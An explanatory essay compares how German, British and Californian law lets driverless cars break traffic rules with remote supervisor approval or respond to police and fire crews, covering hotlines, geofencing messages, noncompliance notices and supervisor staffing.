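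The procedure comes from a 2021 law that added sections 1d to 1l to Germany's Road Traffic Act. The federal government gave its reasons for each section in a bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). A parliamentary committee recommended passing the bill with amendments, so the Act's wording may differ in places. The basic procedure survived, and the implementing regulation, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), refers to it by the same paragraph numbers.

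The law covers cars that drive themselves within a defined operating area. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority, issues a permit for the vehicle, and another authority, usually at state level, approves the area. The vehicle's keeper, normally the company running the service, must provide a technical supervisor, an individual who can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car constantly and may look after several cars, as long as each gets attention when it needs it.

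### Passing a broken-down lorry

Suppose a lorry has broken down in the car's lane on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. The government's notes on the bill discuss almost the same situation. Human drivers wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic and pass the lorry one after another. The government didn't expect early driverless cars to always manage this kind of cooperation, especially where it seems to involve breaking a rule.

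Under section 1e, the car must obey the traffic rules for drivers on its own. Every path past the lorry crosses the solid line, so the car stops behind the lorry in a minimal risk condition. The bill defines this as a state that gives other people the greatest possible safety, with due regard to the traffic. This definition is close to the one Smith wants for the industry standard, and a car blocking an ambulance would hardly meet it. If a car in this state endangers traffic, the implementing regulation requires someone to remove it from the road without delay.

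The stopped car then sends the supervisor one or more possible manoeuvres, along with data for judging them. If the supervisor releases one, the car carries it out by itself, so this is remote assistance and not teleoperation. (Germany regulated remote driving separately in 2025, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the parliament's research service.)

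The car still has to choose when to go. Suppose it needs to drive 50 metres in the oncoming lane at 15 kilometres per hour, which takes 12 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 167 metres in that time, so the road must be clear for about 217 metres ahead. If the supervisor takes 30 seconds to decide, an oncoming car can travel more than 400 metres between the proposal and the answer, so the pictures the supervisor saw are too old for judging the gap. A sensible release therefore allows the car to cross the line when the car judges that the road is clear.

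When the car cannot solve the problem itself, the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre instead. The car must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger other road users or bystanders, refuse it and return to a minimal risk condition. The German operating permit requires this, while most of the American companies that answered Senator Markey promised something similar voluntarily.

The duty to refuse covers dangerous instructions but doesn't mention unlawful ones. If the supervisor wrongly told the car to cross a solid line on an empty road, this clause wouldn't stop it. The clause would have stopped the Austin Waymo from passing the school bus only if doing so counted as endangering someone. The American companies' promises also depend on what counts as endangering someone.

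Unlike the agent in Austin, the supervisor can at least see what approval will lead to. But the car proposes a breach only if it identifies the manoeuvre as one. A car that had misidentified the stop arms as folded would have driven past the bus without requesting approval.

### Does approval make the breach lawful?

The government's notes describe the supervisor as approving manoeuvres that would violate rules "in the abstract" because they are permissible in the specific situation, such as passing a crashed vehicle on the wrong side of the road. This could mean that the supervisor has the power to suspend the rule, a bit like a police officer, or that the circumstances already justify the manoeuvre and the supervisor only recognises this on the car's behalf.

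The second reading seems better. The notes refer to cars "supposedly" breaking rules, which suggests that the government saw these breaches as more apparent than real. The first reading would also let a company's employee do what no human driver can, since a driver behind the same lorry has nobody to ask for permission. If the second reading is right, a supervisor's approval doesn't make it lawful for the car to run a working red light because a passenger is late.

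The government gives a faulty traffic light stuck on red as an example of a situation for the supervisor to handle. Under the ranked rules described earlier, a car would wait there forever. The German procedure lets it proceed once the supervisor approves, without lowering the rank of the red-light rule. Engineers still have to decide how long the light must stay red before the car requests approval. If the longest normal red phase is two minutes, a car that waits only 90 seconds will send the supervisor needless requests at working lights, while one that waits ten minutes will hold up traffic.

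The notes exclude brief disturbances from the procedure. The car has to handle those itself, and there would be no time to ask the supervisor. If an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, the regulation requires the car to recognise the ambulance and carry out a suitable manoeuvre. Manas and Paschke read German law to mean that crossing the stop line to make way isn't a breach.

### Why the officer's wave needs no approval

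The same reasoning applies when a police officer waves the car through a red light. Section 36 of Germany's road traffic regulations gives police directions priority over all other orders and rules, so the car complies with traffic law by going. It therefore doesn't need the supervisor's approval, which is required when the car can continue only by breaking the law.

Section 36 also states that police directions do not relieve a road user of the duty of care, a point that the *Convention on Road Traffic* leaves open. A car in Germany can therefore lawfully wait for a cyclist to clear the junction before it follows the officer's wave.

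The implementing regulation makes recognising police directions part of the driving task. The car must detect them and take them into account in its speed and path, as it does with traffic lights and signs, but the regulation sets no error rate for this. The next item on the list, about giving way, is much more specific. It requires a computed time to collision of more than three seconds with anyone who has priority, and an engineer can test a car against that number. For police directions, the manufacturer has to propose test scenarios, and the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt chooses among them.

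A company can't avoid the problem by choosing an easier operating area. If a car can't follow a traffic rule, the government's solution is to keep it away from places where the rule matters, such as level crossings without barriers. That works for level crossings because their locations are fixed, but police officers may have to direct traffic at any junction after a crash or a power cut.

If the car can't tell whether the person in the junction is a police officer, it may ask the supervisor. The notes allow for cases in which a stopped car can't decide whether a manoeuvre is permissible. The supervisor might recognise the uniform in the pictures and approve the manoeuvre. But the supervisor can't cancel an officer's order, so if they refuse because the picture is blurred, the car is disobeying the police, even if the decision was cautious.

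Together, the two examples show how the regulation can delay a car that a police officer has told to move. Suppose the car has stopped behind the lorry in a minimal risk condition, and an officer arrives and waves it across the solid line. Under traffic law, the officer's order is enough to permit the crossing. But if the car has no steering wheel or pedals, the regulation lets it leave the minimal risk condition only when the supervisor initiates this, and the supervisor must first investigate why the car stopped and document the result. The officer would have to wait. Engineers can reduce the problem by treating a wait at a red light as ordinary driving, so that the car can set off again without anyone's help. They have fewer options behind the lorry, because the bill requires the minimal risk condition there.

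### The supervisor's qualifications

The regulation requires supervisors to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence for the right class of vehicle, and have no more than three penalty points.

An engineering degree helps a supervisor understand why a car has stopped, but it is less clearly useful for deciding whether the car may cross a solid line. That decision takes knowledge of traffic law and driving experience, and a driving licence is the only listed qualification that requires a test of either. The regulation relaxes the degree requirement by letting supervisors use helpers, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead. Helpers must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test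 with simulated malfunctions. They may approve manoeuvres if they hold the right licence.

The number of qualified people limits the size of a fleet. Suppose one person takes two minutes on average to assess a proposal, and each car meets a scene that needs approval once in ten hours of driving. With 100 cars, ten proposals arrive each hour. The queueing formula used for the San Francisco power cut gives an average of three minutes between a proposal and its answer:

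$$T=\frac{1}{0.5-0.167}\approx 3\text{ minutes}$$

Here 0.5 is the number of proposals per minute that the person can assess, and 0.167 is the number per minute that arrive. With 200 cars the average rises to six minutes, and with 290 to an hour. The bill sets no maximum number of cars per supervisor. It requires only that the supervisor can still perform the duties in each case, which someone with 290 cars couldn't do.

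Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, proposes letting a company or other legal person act as the supervisor, with clearly assigned roles inside the organisation. Bitkom argues that this would make it easier to divide the work and run larger fleets. In 2021 the government considered and rejected letting institutions act as supervisors, because it feared that a company's internal organisation would interfere with the supervisor's duties.

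A fleet that runs day and night needs a team, but a named person who could lose their licence has a reason to look carefully before approving anything. That reason weakens if the approval comes from "the control centre". The rule on helpers already allows a team under one responsible person, so Bitkom's proposal would change who is responsible more than how the work gets done.

### Liability and records

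The keeper bears most of the financial risk. If the keeper delegates the supervisor's tasks to an employee or another firm, the keeper is generally liable for that person's fault. The bill also requires the keeper to buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor.

Anyone the car injures usually doesn't need to prove that the supervisor made a mistake, because German law holds a vehicle's keeper liable for accidents even when the keeper isn't at fault. Vehicles that can't go faster than 20 kilometres per hour are normally exempt from this strict liability. The bill removes the exemption for vehicles driving autonomously, which matters because many driverless shuttle buses are slow. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste consider victims well protected and see dividing the cost between insurers and manufacturers afterwards as the harder problem.

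The keeper must also store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, including the number and times of released manoeuvres, the commands sent to the car from outside, and the delay on the connection. A list of amendments from the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber that represents the German states, adds a requirement that manufacturers build the cars so that keepers can store this data.

Records like these would help to explain the Austin case and would show how often cars depend on people, a figure the American companies did not disclose. In Germany the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt may demand the data from the keeper, and the bill lets it pass them to universities for accident research if they contain no personal information. A count of approvals has little value by itself. Researchers would also need the proposals that supervisors rejected and a check on whether the approved ones were justified.

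### Many trials and few regular services

Germany has had this procedure for five years, but cars that could use it are still rare. In May 2026 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found that nobody had introduced level 4 systems on a significant scale. Many German cities were running trials in public transport, and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis that year.

The trials are a poor test of remote approval, because a vehicle on a trial permit needs a supervisor who is on site and monitors it constantly. Someone sitting in a shuttle bus can look past the lorry through the windscreen and take over if the bus misjudges the gap. A remote supervisor with ten other cars to look after has a much harder job approving the same manoeuvre. Trial operators must plan to collect data on how often vehicles needed a release, so the trials could at least show how common such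 scenes are.

Bitkom also complains that extending an operating area to neighbouring streets can amount to applying for a new approval. If so, companies have a reason to stay on a few well-known routes, where a car seldom needs to propose a breach.

### Britain's three questions

Britain asked which breaches the public would accept. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which recommend law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, spent three years reviewing the law for self-driving vehicles. In their first consultation, in November 2018, they asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit within tolerances, or edge through pedestrians, according to TransportXtra's *Law review for automated vehicles* (2018).

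Human drivers commit these breaches at their own discretion, without being instructed to, and the German procedure would deal with each of them differently.

A supervisor could never approve general speeding, because a car that can drive at 50 km/h never needs to drive at 55 to continue. A supervisor could in principle approve mounting the pavement if it were the only way past an obstacle, but the approval would probably come too late for an ambulance already behind the car.

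Edging through pedestrians is the hardest of the three cases. Outside a football stadium after a match, a car that never moves while someone is in front of it may be stuck for half an hour, and people who know it will always stop have no reason to let it pass. But edging forward works only because pedestrians move to avoid being touched by the car. A German supervisor might approve creeping forward at walking pace, but the car would still have to refuse if this endangered anyone, and in a dense crowd it nearly always does.

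The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses also covered vehicles programmed never to mount the pavement, and the auditing of training data. An audit would be relevant to a system like Tesla's, which learns from human drivers.

The commissions' final recommendations changed who is responsible for a breach. The Scottish Law Commission text proposes a scheme for authorising vehicles as self-driving. Once the self-driving system is engaged, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or running a red light. So if the car ignores an officer's order to stop while driving itself, the user-in-charge should not be prosecuted.

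The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 put the authorisation scheme and the immunity into law. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the Act counts it as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This standard applies to the vehicle's driving as a whole. If regulators accepted, say, one infraction per 100,000 kilometres, a fleet that drives a million kilometres a week could commit ten a week and still meet the standard, without needing a human to approve any of them beforehand.

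The British approach avoids the queue for a supervisor and works in situations that last only a few seconds. It is weaker at judging individual decisions, since a low overall rate doesn't show whether a particular breach was justified. A low rate could also hide a failure to obey police officers, so regulators would have to measure that separately.

British traffic law also makes some approvals unnecessary. The Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so a car in Britain can overtake, without approval, the broken-down lorry that would stop it in Germany.

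### The international rules

The German supervisor exists partly because of international law. The government wanted to comply with the *Convention on Road Traffic*, which assumed that every vehicle had a driver. It relied on a 2018 resolution of the United Nations' Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, under which driverless operation is compatible with the treaty if a person inside or outside the vehicle can deactivate the system. This is why the supervisor must be able to stop the car, but Germany itself added the supervisor's role in approving breaches of traffic rules.

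The UN's Economic Commission for Europe also writes technical regulations for vehicles, and in 2021 it was still working on those for autonomous cars. Germany closed some of the gaps with its own regulation. Where nobody could yet test a requirement, the government accepted the manufacturer's declaration for a transitional period. The European Union now has its own approval for level 4 vehicles, but as of May 2026 it was limited to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles.

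The Wissenschaftliche Dienste report that studies and industry bodies regard the lack of internationally harmonised rules as the biggest obstacle to selling such cars widely. For example, a manufacturer that sells the same car in Germany and Britain has to build it to stop and ask a supervisor before passing the lorry in Germany, but to pass it on its own in Britain.

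## California: police and fire crews giving orders to a car with no driver

In the German procedure, the car first proposes a manoeuvre, but at a fire or an armed arrest, the crew on the scene decides what has to happen. They may want a car to reverse away from a hose, cross a solid line, leave on the wrong side of the road or keep out of the street altogether. They would shout such an order to a human driver through the window, and since July 2026, California law has given them other ways to instruct a car with no driver.

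### Headlights, hoses and an armed arrest

On 1 April 2022 a San Francisco police officer stopped a robotaxi that was driving at night without headlights. It belonged to Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. *Watch a Cruise robotaxi get pulled over by SF police* (Crowe, 2022) describes a video in which the officer tries the driver's door, finds it locked and walks back to his patrol car. The robotaxi then drives off. Less than ten seconds later it pulls over and flashes its hazard lights.

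Cruise said that the car, which had appeared to flee, had yielded to the patrol car and stopped in its lane. Once the officer was clear of it, the company said, its staff directed it to the nearest safe place, across the junction. The car could respond to a patrol car behind it, but it seems people had to work out that the officer wanted this car in particular and where it should go. Cruise had given the police a dedicated phone number for such cases, and an officer contacted the company. It is unclear whether anyone warned him that the car was about to move.

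Fire crews had worse encounters. In June 2022, a Cruise car ran over a hose in use at a San Francisco fire, according to *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023). In late January 2023, another Cruise car was about to do the same when firefighters smashed its front window to stop it.

The firefighters wanted the second car to stay where it was. Phoning Cruise would probably have taken too long, since a car moving at 5 kilometres per hour covers ten metres in about seven seconds. A firefighter could have stood in front of the car, which should stop for any pedestrian, but would then have had to stay there instead of fighting the fire. It is unclear what either car detected. A hose lies close to the ground, so the software may have missed it or classified it as something a car can safely drive over.

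Jalopnik's *Waymo Robotaxi Casually Cruises Through Felony Stop In Progress* describes a Waymo driving passengers through an armed arrest in Los Angeles, but doesn't give the date. Police had blocked the far side of a junction and were pointing guns at a pickup truck, whose driver was already on the ground. The Waymo turned left past the truck, slowed almost to a stop and briefly switched on its right indicator. The officers shouted at it to keep moving, and eventually it did.

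The indicator suggests that the car had detected the police lights and was trying to pull over. That is usually the right response, and Transport Topics' *First Responders Work With Developers to ‘Teach’ Self-Driving Cars to Pull Over* reports that Waymo designs its cars to do so when police come up behind them with lights flashing. Here the officers wanted the car to keep moving, but they could only shout, and it may have moved on because the road was clear rather than because anyone shouted. Jalopnik notes that a patrol car parked across the junction would have kept the Waymo out, because its software avoids solid objects. The Los Angeles police said the car had not influenced their tactics, and they later closed the junction.

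### Thirty seconds to reach a person

Suppose a firefighter wants a car to reverse 20 metres, turn round and leave across a double yellow line. A gesture classifier that chooses between stop, go and no command cannot represent this order. Even if engineers added "reverse", the gesture wouldn't specify how far to reverse or which way to leave, which the firefighter could explain to another person in five seconds.

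California's law therefore gives crews a quick way to reach a person. Assemblymember Phil Ting, who wrote the law as Assembly Bill 1777, had ridden in a driverless car and found it safe, but he wanted the state to "get ahead of the game" before such cars became common, according to the California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2024). The bill became law in September 2024. Its emergency provisions and the matching parts of the DMV's rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

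The bill's section on emergencies, in FindLaw's copy, requires companies to staff a dedicated phone line whenever their driverless cars are on public roads and to answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that lets a nearby emergency official reach a remote human within 30 seconds. Heavy goods trucks need the phone line but not the voice device. Emergency officials include police, firefighters, ambulance crews and dispatchers. Waymo's hotline would have failed the 30-second standard during the December 2025 power cut.

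Moving the car takes longer than getting someone to answer the call. If the call takes 30 seconds to connect, the firefighter explains for 15, the remote agent spends 20 checking the cameras and drawing a path, and the car needs ten to check the path and set off, the total is 75 seconds. All but the first of these figures are invented. That delay is acceptable when a car is parked across the doors of a fire station, but it is too long when a car is about to cross a hose, so crews will still need the car to respond to a raised hand.

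The law is less clear about what the remote human must be able to do. It requires the ability to immobilise the car, let an official move it, "or cause the autonomous vehicle to move as directed". Read literally, "or" would let a company provide only the first ability, even when a crew needed the car out of the way. A court would probably consider the law's purpose and require more, but the California DMV copied the wording into its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

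The section also doesn't settle whether an emergency official can set a traffic rule aside. California's traffic code already lets a police officer direct a driver past a red light. A dispatcher or a paramedic can now ask for a car to be moved "as directed", but the section doesn't address whether the car may cross a double yellow line to comply. The DMV's rules may help, because companies must certify that their cars are designed to obey the Vehicle Code "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. Crossing the line to let an ambulance through fits that exception, but doing so because the crew would like more room to park is harder to justify.

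The exception also lets the car refuse some orders. If a firefighter tells a car to reverse and its sensors detect a child behind it, the car should stay put. Most of the companies that answered Senator Markey promised that their cars would reject unsafe guidance from a remote agent. But a crew may ask for something the software wrongly classifies as unsafe, such as driving between two fire engines with little clearance. The remote agent can repeat the request but may not be able to make the car comply.

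Some cars have an override system that lets a person on the scene move them manually. The law requires companies to give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and to train them to use it. This is the most flexible option, since a firefighter can drive the car wherever it needs to go, but it takes that firefighter away from the fire. The section doesn't require every car to have one.

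### An electronic order to leave or keep away

In 2019, Transport Topics described a system in which a state trooper getting out of a patrol car would tap a handheld device to make every driverless car nearby stay away, but warned of many practical and legal hurdles. Assembly Bill 1777 adopted a version called an emergency geofencing message, in which an official identifies an area and sets how long cars must avoid it. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

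Such a message can reach cars that are still several streets away, and it doesn't depend on a camera recognising a uniform through smoke. It could have kept the Waymo away from the armed arrest in Los Angeles if someone had sent it early enough. An officer with a gun drawn can't type a message, so a dispatcher would have to send it.

The company can also verify who sent the message, which is much harder with a gesture. For example, a police department could sign its messages with a secret digital key, so the company's computers could check that the department sent them and that nobody had altered them. A time stamp would prevent anyone from reusing an old message. But the law doesn't require any method of authentication, and it allows any "commonly available communication methods", which could include an ordinary phone call. It gives the company 30 business days to set things up after an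 official asks to start sending messages, which is enough time to agree on a method. The DMV also requires companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against false commands.

A forged message could send robotaxis away from a whole district, whereas a man in a fake uniform can mislead only the cars near him. But avoiding a few streets for five minutes is fairly harmless, so if a doubtful message only tells cars to keep away, a company can reasonably obey it at once and phone the agency to confirm it. A message that authorised cars to pass red lights would need to meet a threshold closer to the 99.9% used earlier.

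A message is clearer than a hand wave, but it can still be ambiguous. An official may describe the area by a street address or a junction. "Fifth and Main" could mean the junction itself or the four blocks around it, so two companies could draw different boundaries from the same words. A shape drawn on a map would avoid this.

The two-minute limit matters more than it might seem. Suppose the avoidance area is a square 400 metres across, a company has six cars per square kilometre, and they average 15 kilometres per hour, all invented figures. The square covers 0.16 square kilometres, so about one car is already inside. In two minutes a car travels 500 metres. Cars that could drive straight in during that time are in four strips, one on each side of the square, each 400 metres by 500. Together the strips cover 0.8 square kilometres and contain 4.8 cars. If a quarter of these are heading towards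 the square, the number that enter is

$$6\times0.8\times\tfrac14=1.2$$

So one more car is likely to arrive before the company has to issue a direction. If the company passes the message on automatically within ten seconds, the expected number of arrivals falls to 0.1. People at the scene may take longer than either of these periods to think of sending a message.

The DMV also weakened the rule while drafting it. The California DMV (2025) first proposed barring driverless cars from operating in a closed area until the agency that closed it authorised travel again. The California DMV (2026) replaced this ban with a requirement that the company issue a direction to its fleet. The change makes some sense, since the ban would have put a car in breach even while it was driving out. But the final text sets no deadline for cars to leave. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo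 and other robotaxis*, wrote that companies must ensure cars can be moved out within two minutes, which is stricter than the rule.

The California DMV's own announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is also stricter. It states that cars inside the area must leave, that no others may enter, and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. A company whose car ignored a direction could argue that it complied by sending the direction on time. The DMV could still act against its permit on other grounds, such as an unreasonable risk of injury.

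When a crew needs one car to make a particular move, a geofencing message is a poor substitute for a gesture because it can't specify, for example, that the car should reverse to the hydrant and leave on the left. It can also conflict with a gesture, for instance when an officer waves a car through the avoidance area because that is the quickest way out of a blocked street. The law doesn't rank the two orders. That car should probably follow the officer, because the officer can see the street and the person who sent the message may be in an office across town.

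| Channel | Time before the order can take effect | What it can express | How to check who is giving the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gesture | A second or two | Stop, go, perhaps a direction | The car's cameras must recognise the person |
| Voice device or phone | Up to 30 seconds to reach a human, then the conversation | Almost anything | The remote agent can question the caller and look at the camera feed |
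| Manual override, if the car has one | As long as it takes to get in | Anything a driver could do | Company training and access procedures |
| Geofencing message | Up to two minutes before the company directs its fleet | Leave or avoid an area for a set time | The company can verify the agency in advance |

### Notices instead of tickets

In autumn 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket. A moving violation went on a human driver's licence, and the car had no human driver, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Under the new system, the company is responsible for the violation because it is the one that can correct the car's behaviour.

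Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer asks for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The DMV can then demand sensor data, video and the software's steering and braking commands.

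The CBS News headline *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* is slightly misleading, because neither the statute on notices nor the DMV's rules set a fine for these notices. Earlier drafts of the bill would have had police cite the manufacturer directly, according to the history in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). Under the gentler final law, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute it, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*.

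The lack of a fine probably matters less than the DMV's power to restrict a company's permit. At the $150 that Illinois charges for disobeying an officer, a company whose cars committed 100 violations a week would pay $780,000 a year, which a large robotaxi operator could treat as a running cost. The DMV can do much more damage by limiting the size of the fleet, barring it from certain areas or types of road, shortening its hours or requiring a test driver in each car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately against an "imminent hazard", which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while the department investigates.

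On 17 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on that ground (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The same day, Waymo paused freeway driving across the United States, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Although the order wasn't about emergency scenes, it shows that the department is willing to restrict a large company's permit at short notice.

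Counting notices would be a poor way to measure how well cars obey emergency crews. The form must identify the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate, but it need not record whether anyone was directing traffic. Firefighters can't issue notices, because the law gives that power only to peace officers. Companies must also report quarterly on cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, including whether each car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. These reports would have included a car standing in front of a fire engine, but not the Cruise car that ran over the hose in June 2022, because it kept moving.

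### What fire departments and companies object to

The San Francisco Fire Department has complained repeatedly about driverless cars entering emergency zones and affecting its work, CBS News reports. A faster hotline solves only part of the problem, because crews call it after a car is already in the way. Geofencing messages can help earlier, especially if dispatchers send one whenever they send a fire engine. But the engine also needs clear streets on the way to the fire, and a small area around the burning building doesn't include them. If dispatchers draw larger areas that cover the route, they will push robotaxis onto other streets that a second engine may need.

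Cruise defended its stationary cars by telling Guzman that they sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause when unsure of the safest path. Pausing is a reasonable default on an ordinary street, but at a fire it can leave the car where the crew needs to work. Waymo argued that its cars made few unplanned stops for the distance they had driven. Distance is a fair basis for comparing those stops with other traffic problems, but a fire chief would want to know how often the cars cause trouble at emergency scenes, because a car could drive 100,000 miles without any other incident and still mishandle half of the few fires it came across.

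Companies have said less against the new rules than one might expect. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that California already supervised its cars closely, and told reporters in April that it was reviewing the regulations. The industry's trade association praised them as "a clear, workable path" without addressing the notices specifically. (The same package opened the state to driverless heavy trucks, which gave the industry a good reason to welcome it.)

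Dave Cortese, a state senator from San Jose, thinks the rules may change little in the short term. His Senate Bill 1246 would limit how many cars one remote operator may monitor. A company could reply that the 30-second limit already forces it to employ enough people, and that a fixed ratio would tie staffing to fleet size even as the cars came to need less help. That argument is good on a normal day but weaker during an earthquake, when dozens of crews may phone at once. The DMV could test this by having several fire departments call the same company at the same time and measuring how long the last car takes to move.
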